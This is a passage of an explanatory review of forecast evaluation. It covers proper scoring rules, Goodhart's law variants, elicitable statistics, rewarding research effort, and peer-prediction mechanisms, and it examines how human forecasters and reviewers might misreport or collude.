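An evaluator whose payments are limited can't protect against every outside offer through payments alone. If the payments always lie between $0 and $100, a misreport can never cost the forecaster more than $100. If someone else offers her $101 for a particular report, she will give it under any such payment rule. The evaluator therefore has to assume that outside offers are smaller than the penalties for misreporting, or find a way to prevent them.

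*Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers* (Koumpis, Kar and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to electricity. Each day a market operator asks buyers how much power they will need the next day and schedules power stations to match the total. A second market covers any shortfall on the day. Some buyers also own generators and sell in the second market, so they profit when the reports are too low. The operator sees total consumption but has no reliable figure for each buyer, so it can't score each report against that buyer's actual consumption.

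In their model, an ordinary buyer's gain from under-reporting disappears as the market grows, but a buyer with generators still gains from it. They propose forecasting total demand with and without each buyer's report, then charging the buyer according to how much the report worsened the forecast. A large enough charge makes honest reporting every buyer's best strategy, but honest buyers whose needs differ from the average also lose money.

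In three European countries, the amounts sold a day ahead were regularly below actual use, especially overnight and in the evening. Koumpis and colleagues argue that honest errors wouldn't be so one-sided. They also tested real data for deliberate misreporting, but this is weaker evidence because they inferred the buyers' motives by assuming that the reports were close to the most profitable ones.

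Mechanism design also explains why an evaluator can consider only proper scores. Liu and Saona (2026) note in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* that if a scoring rule gives a forecaster a best report for every belief, some proper rule makes the same payments. Under absolute error, for example, a forecaster who thinks an event is more than 50% likely reports 100%. The evaluator could instead ask for her belief and pay her as if she had reported 100%. Honesty is then optimal, but the evaluator gains little, because a forecaster who believes 70% gets the same payment for reporting 90%.

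### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways pursuing a measure can break its link with the goal.

In the regressional variant, the measure is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest score also favours good luck. The winners of Aldous's simulated tournaments fit this pattern well. If skill and luck both follow a bell curve and contribute equally to the spread of scores, a winner's lead in skill is on average half her lead in score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as the easiest to overcome, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. However, this variant can arise without strategic behaviour, and *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online reply, questions whether the original law was about anything like it.

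The distribution of the noise also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed noise does little harm, but that if extreme errors are common enough, higher scores among the top scores go with worse results on the actual goal. Brier scores averaged over many independent questions have nearly normal noise. Rankings of traders by profit may be less safe, because a few huge bets can decide them.

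In the extremal variant, the measure tracks the goal over its usual range but not at the extremes. In the earlier example with 1,000 blocks of three events, an honest forecaster's calibration error was typically about 13 events out of 3,000, while the forecaster who cancelled her errors had an error of zero. A perfect score was therefore a sign of manipulation. The example fits this variant only loosely, because she reached the extreme on purpose and the variant can occur without any opponent.

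In the causal variant, the evaluator's own action breaks the link between a forecast's score and its usefulness. If a government responds to a forecast of an outbreak by imposing social distancing, and this prevents the outbreak, the forecast gets a bad score even though it was useful. The late trades in Bitcoin also changed the outcome, but the bettors made those trades, so that case belongs to the fourth variant.

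The adversarial variant covers people whose goals differ from the evaluator's. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. An employee who delays a product launch to make her forecast come true acts much like the cobra breeders. A forecaster who skips hard questions is different, because skipping them changes only what the evaluator sees. The engineer who exaggerated the danger to a dam had a goal of her own before anyone scored her.

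Most of the failures in earlier sections belong to this last variant, which is too broad to be very useful, according to the online reply. For instance, classifying a failure this way doesn't identify a remedy. Better payments can stop forecasters from exaggerating in a contest, but a question about a product launch that one employee can delay may need to be replaced with a different one.

### Which quantities have a proper score

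Before considering forecasters' motives, an evaluator should check whether any score can elicit the quantity in question. Someone forecasting tomorrow's rainfall will report the mean of her distribution if she minimises her expected squared error, and the median if she minimises her expected absolute error. Raising her report lowers her expected absolute error whenever the rainfall is more likely to be above it than below. For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 0 or 1, the median is whichever value is more likely, so absolute error leads to reports of 0% or 100%.

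The variance, which measures how spread out the distribution is, has no such score. Suppose a score did make the true variance the best report. A forecaster who is certain of 0 mm would do best to report a variance of 0, and so would one who is certain of 10 mm. Now suppose a fair coin decides between 0 mm and 10 mm. The expected score of each report is the average of its scores in the two certain cases. A report of 0 is best in both, so it is also best on average. But the true variance is now 25, which contradicts the assumption that the true variance is the best report.

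The same argument shows that a quantity can have a score of its own only if, whenever two distributions share a value of it, every mixture of them shares that value too. This condition, called convexity of level sets, goes back to Osband (1985). Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) explain in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that an evaluator can obtain the variance by asking for two numbers. The forecaster reports the mean rainfall and the mean of its square, each scored by squared error. In the coin example these are 5 and 50, so the variance is 50 − 5² = 25. Banks also measure risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. It has no score of its own either, but it can be scored together with the threshold that defines those cases.

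The condition is necessary but not always sufficient. According to *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020), it is sufficient for single numbers under certain regularity conditions, but the mode (the most likely value) meets it and still has no proper score.

The failure is more serious for extreme events. Suppose a forecaster thinks enormous floods are practically impossible. If she mixes in a one-in-a-million chance of a distribution with far more extreme floods, her expected score hardly changes, while her forecast for the very largest floods changes completely. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, under mild conditions, no finite list of extra questions solves this. Even if she reports her whole distribution under a proper score, arbitrarily large errors about the extremes can go undetected.

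### Paying for effort

A proper score doesn't by itself make research worthwhile. Suppose a forecaster believes 50% and expects some evidence to move her to either 40% or 60%, with equal probability. Her expected Brier loss is 0.25 without the evidence and 0.24 with it. If a full unit of loss costs her $100, the evidence is worth $1 to her, so she won't spend an afternoon collecting it.

The gain is small because it equals the average squared change in her belief. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) looks for the proper score that gives the largest gain from research when every payment must stay between zero and a fixed maximum. (Without a maximum, the evaluator could increase the gain by multiplying all the payments.) For a yes-or-no event, the best score offers a choice between two bets. With a starting belief of 50% and a maximum of $100, she names the side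 she thinks more likely and receives $100 if she is right. She expects $50 without the evidence and $60 with it, so the evidence is now worth $10 to her.

If the forecaster starts from a 20% chance of rain, she chooses between a bet that pays $100 if it rains and one that pays $25 if it stays dry. Both are worth $20 before any research. Suppose research is equally likely to move her forecast to 0% or 40%. At 0% she would take the dry bet, worth $25, and at 40% the rain bet, worth $40. The average is $32.50, so she expects to gain $12.50 from the research, compared with $4 under the Brier score.

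On a graph of expected payment against belief, the two bets form a V whose lowest point is at the starting belief. Its sides are straight, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. With the V at 50%, a forecaster who believes 60% can say 99% without lowering her expected payment. Li and colleagues point out that adding a small amount of a strictly proper score fixes this. If the Brier score determines a tenth of the payment, evidence that moves her from 50% to 40% or 60% raises her expected payment by $9.10, and saying 99% instead of 60% lowers it by about $1.50.

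The evaluator also has to know the forecaster's starting belief. If the point of the V is at 50% but the forecaster starts at 20%, research that moves her to 0% or 40% doesn't raise her expected payment, because she will bet on dry weather either way. An evaluator who doesn't know the starting belief may do better with the Brier score. If the best rule would give a gain of *c*, as a share of the maximum payment, the Brier score gives at least *c*². No rule that ignores the starting belief can guarantee more than 32*c*². *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) studies the case in between, where the evaluator knows only part of what the research might reveal and wants the rule with the best worst case.

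Averaging scores across several questions can remove most of the incentive to do research. Suppose there are 20 questions, all starting at 50%, and research has a 5% chance of settling each one. If the evaluator averages the payments from the two-bet rule, the research is worth $2.50 to the forecaster. If she can instead choose which one question counts after doing her research, she will know at least one answer 64% of the time, and the research is worth $32. Letting forecasters choose questions distorted the rankings on forecasting platforms, but here the evaluator wants to pay for work, and every forecaster starts at 50% on every question.

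Other research lets the forecaster decide how much information to gather. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers a forecaster who can flip a biased coin as often as she likes before forecasting it, at a fixed cost per flip. It derives an index of how far off her final report will be under each proper score, and finds the score with the lowest index. The two-bet rule has a higher index, and gives her no reason to keep flipping once she is sure which side is more likely.

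Liu and Saona extend the two-bet rule to forecasters whose degree of risk aversion is known. The best rule for a yes-or-no event still treats all reports above the forecaster's starting belief alike and all reports below it alike, but the payment sizes now depend on her risk aversion as well as her starting belief.

### When nobody observes the outcome

The evaluator can never check the answers to some questions, such as what would have happened under a policy the government rejected. For other questions, one possible outcome makes the payment worthless. If a company promises to pay a forecaster for estimating its risk of bankruptcy, with payment due at the end of the quarter, she does best to say 0%, because she will collect only if the company survives.

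The evaluator can then compare people's answers with each other. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review by Lehmann, describes more than 25 ways to do this. The simplest is to pay people when their answers match, but this encourages them to guess the popular answer. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph will write just "lynx" if she expects others to write that.

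Miller and others proposed a better method, peer prediction, in 2005. Suppose an editor asks two reviewers about a paper. Half of all submissions are good, and each reviewer likes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. A reviewer who likes the paper should think it has an 80% chance of being good, so the chance that the other reviewer likes it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If she dislikes it, the chance that the other likes it is 32%. The editor asks each reviewer only for "good" or "bad", turns the answer into a forecast of 68% or 32% that the other will say "good", and gives that forecast a Brier score.

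| What the reviewers do | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Both answer honestly | 0.22 each |
| One lies, the other answers honestly | 0.35 for the liar |
| Both always say "good" | 0.10 each |

If one reviewer is honest, the other does best by being honest too. But both do even better if they always say "good", which they can do without reading the paper.

Peer prediction also requires the editor to know all these probabilities. The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, avoids this by asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It gives higher scores to answers that are more common than the group predicted. With many reviewers, one who likes the paper expects 68% of the others to like it. She expects their average prediction to be only 56%, because those who dislike it will predict 32%. She therefore expects "good" to be more common than predicted,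 and answers honestly. The original version needs a large group, and it too has dishonest equilibria with scores at least as high as those for honesty.

This problem is hard to remove. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) shows that a market that settles on later forecasts instead of outcomes also has an equilibrium in which everyone gives the same uninformative report. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies people who must reduce a fine judgement, such as the quality of an essay, to "high" or "low" and are paid only when their answers match. If most lean towards "high", each has a reason to say "high" more often, and they drift towards all giving the same answer.

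People do find these equilibria. Lehmann's review describes an experiment by Gao and others (2014) in which people played a simple peer prediction game repeatedly and soon coordinated on dishonest answers that paid more. A group with a flat payment was more honest. But the experiment made it easy to coordinate, and answering honestly took no effort. In a study by Karger and others (2021), 1,284 people answered forecasting questions, and some of them earned more for predicting what a separate group of superforecasters would say. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of people with a flat payment, and about as accurate as those of people scored against the real outcomes. These participants couldn't coordinate with the superforecasters, and probably expected them to be close to the truth.

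As a remedy, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013 to pay reviewers when their reports on the same paper match and charge them when their reports on different papers match. Honest reviewers' reports match 68% of the time on the same paper and 50% of the time on different papers, so their expected net payment is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Reviewers who always say "good" match every time in both cases, so they get 1 − 1 = 0.

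However, the reviewers still earn 0.18 if they all swap the meanings of "good" and "bad". *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of mechanisms that aren't given the probabilities in advance, honest reporting can never earn strictly more than every such relabelling. Reviewers can also agree by basing their reports on something irrelevant to quality. If half of the papers are long and everyone calls only the long ones good, they always agree about each paper and earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 without judging quality.

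*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) mentions that Gao and others proposed a different solution, checking a random share of the reports against the truth. A proper score stays proper even if the evaluator applies it only with some fixed probability. For example, an evaluator who asks how likely each of ten studies is to replicate can promise to repeat one chosen at random. Each forecast then has, on average, a tenth of its usual effect on the payment, so the evaluator has to scale up the payments or accept weaker incentives.

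### The main designs compared

| Design | Manipulation it prevents | Assumption it needs | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper score | Misreporting a belief | The forecaster cares only about her expected score and can't change the event | A pass mark |
| Payment with a chance of a prize | Hedging against risk | The prize is worth the same to her whatever happens | Ease of understanding |
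| Event lotteries | Misreporting to come first | Contestants care only about winning and don't collude | Reliable selection of the best forecaster |
| Subsampled calibration | Most of the gain from cancelling errors | She doesn't know which events will count | Exact truthfulness |
| Arbitrage-free payments | Guaranteed profits from collusion | Colluders want a sure gain, not just an expected one | Predictable costs |
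| Randomised decisions | Steering the client's choice | The client will carry out the worse option if the draw selects it | Some good decisions |
| Scoring two forecasters against each other | Making the event more predictable | Both know the same things | Any reward for sharing information |
| Nonmanipulable tests | A guaranteed pass for a pretender | She states her whole theory in advance | A deadline for the verdict |
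| Two-bet score | Skipping the research | The evaluator knows her starting belief | A strong reward for the exact probability |
| Peer prediction | Lying when the others are honest | The others are honest | Protection against coordinated answers |
| Random checks | Coordinated answers | The evaluator can verify any report it selects | The cost of checking |

Randomisation appears in several rows, but a forecaster who cares only about her expected score responds to the average of the possible draws, so a random rule gives her the same incentives as a fixed rule that pays that average. Randomising therefore helps when the evaluator can't apply the average directly, because there is only one prize to give, one option to carry out or money for one check. Subsampled calibration fits this pattern too, because the penalty is itself an average over all the draws. Randomising doesn't stop a pretender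 who knows the odds of each test or colluders whom the evaluator pairs at random, and it doesn't reduce what an outside client will pay for a particular report.

Comparing forecasters with each other removes whatever affects them all equally, such as the difficulty of a question. It can also identify an informed forecaster if the group contains one. But it relies on at least one rival being informed, honest and independent, and it gives forecasters reasons to undermine that condition, because they gain by withholding information from each other and sometimes by colluding. If the outcome is never observed, the evaluation depends entirely on that condition, since a group that agrees on a false answer looks the same as one that agrees on the truth.

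Limited assumptions about the forecaster help in other settings too, and stronger assumptions let the evaluator learn more. Liu and Saona show that if a score with fixed payments has to be proper for every degree of risk aversion in their model, it can essentially reward a forecaster only for naming the likelier outcome, so the evaluator learns only which side of 50% her probability is on. Chambers, Healy and Lambert prove in *Dual Scoring* that if the evaluator knows an upper limit on her risk aversion, some score keeps her misreport as small as the evaluator likes. Reducing all the payments shrinks the misreport, because people mind risk less when little is at stake, but it also reduces the reward for research.

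An evaluation can go wrong if one of its assumptions is false. An evaluator who wrongly rules out the true climate will fail an honest expert, and one who underestimates a forecaster's influence will accept a distorted report. Some assumptions are easy to check. Li and colleagues show that an evaluator can estimate the starting belief for the two-bet rule from past cases with little loss, and an electricity operator can find out which buyers own generators. A private payment for a particular forecast is much harder to detect.
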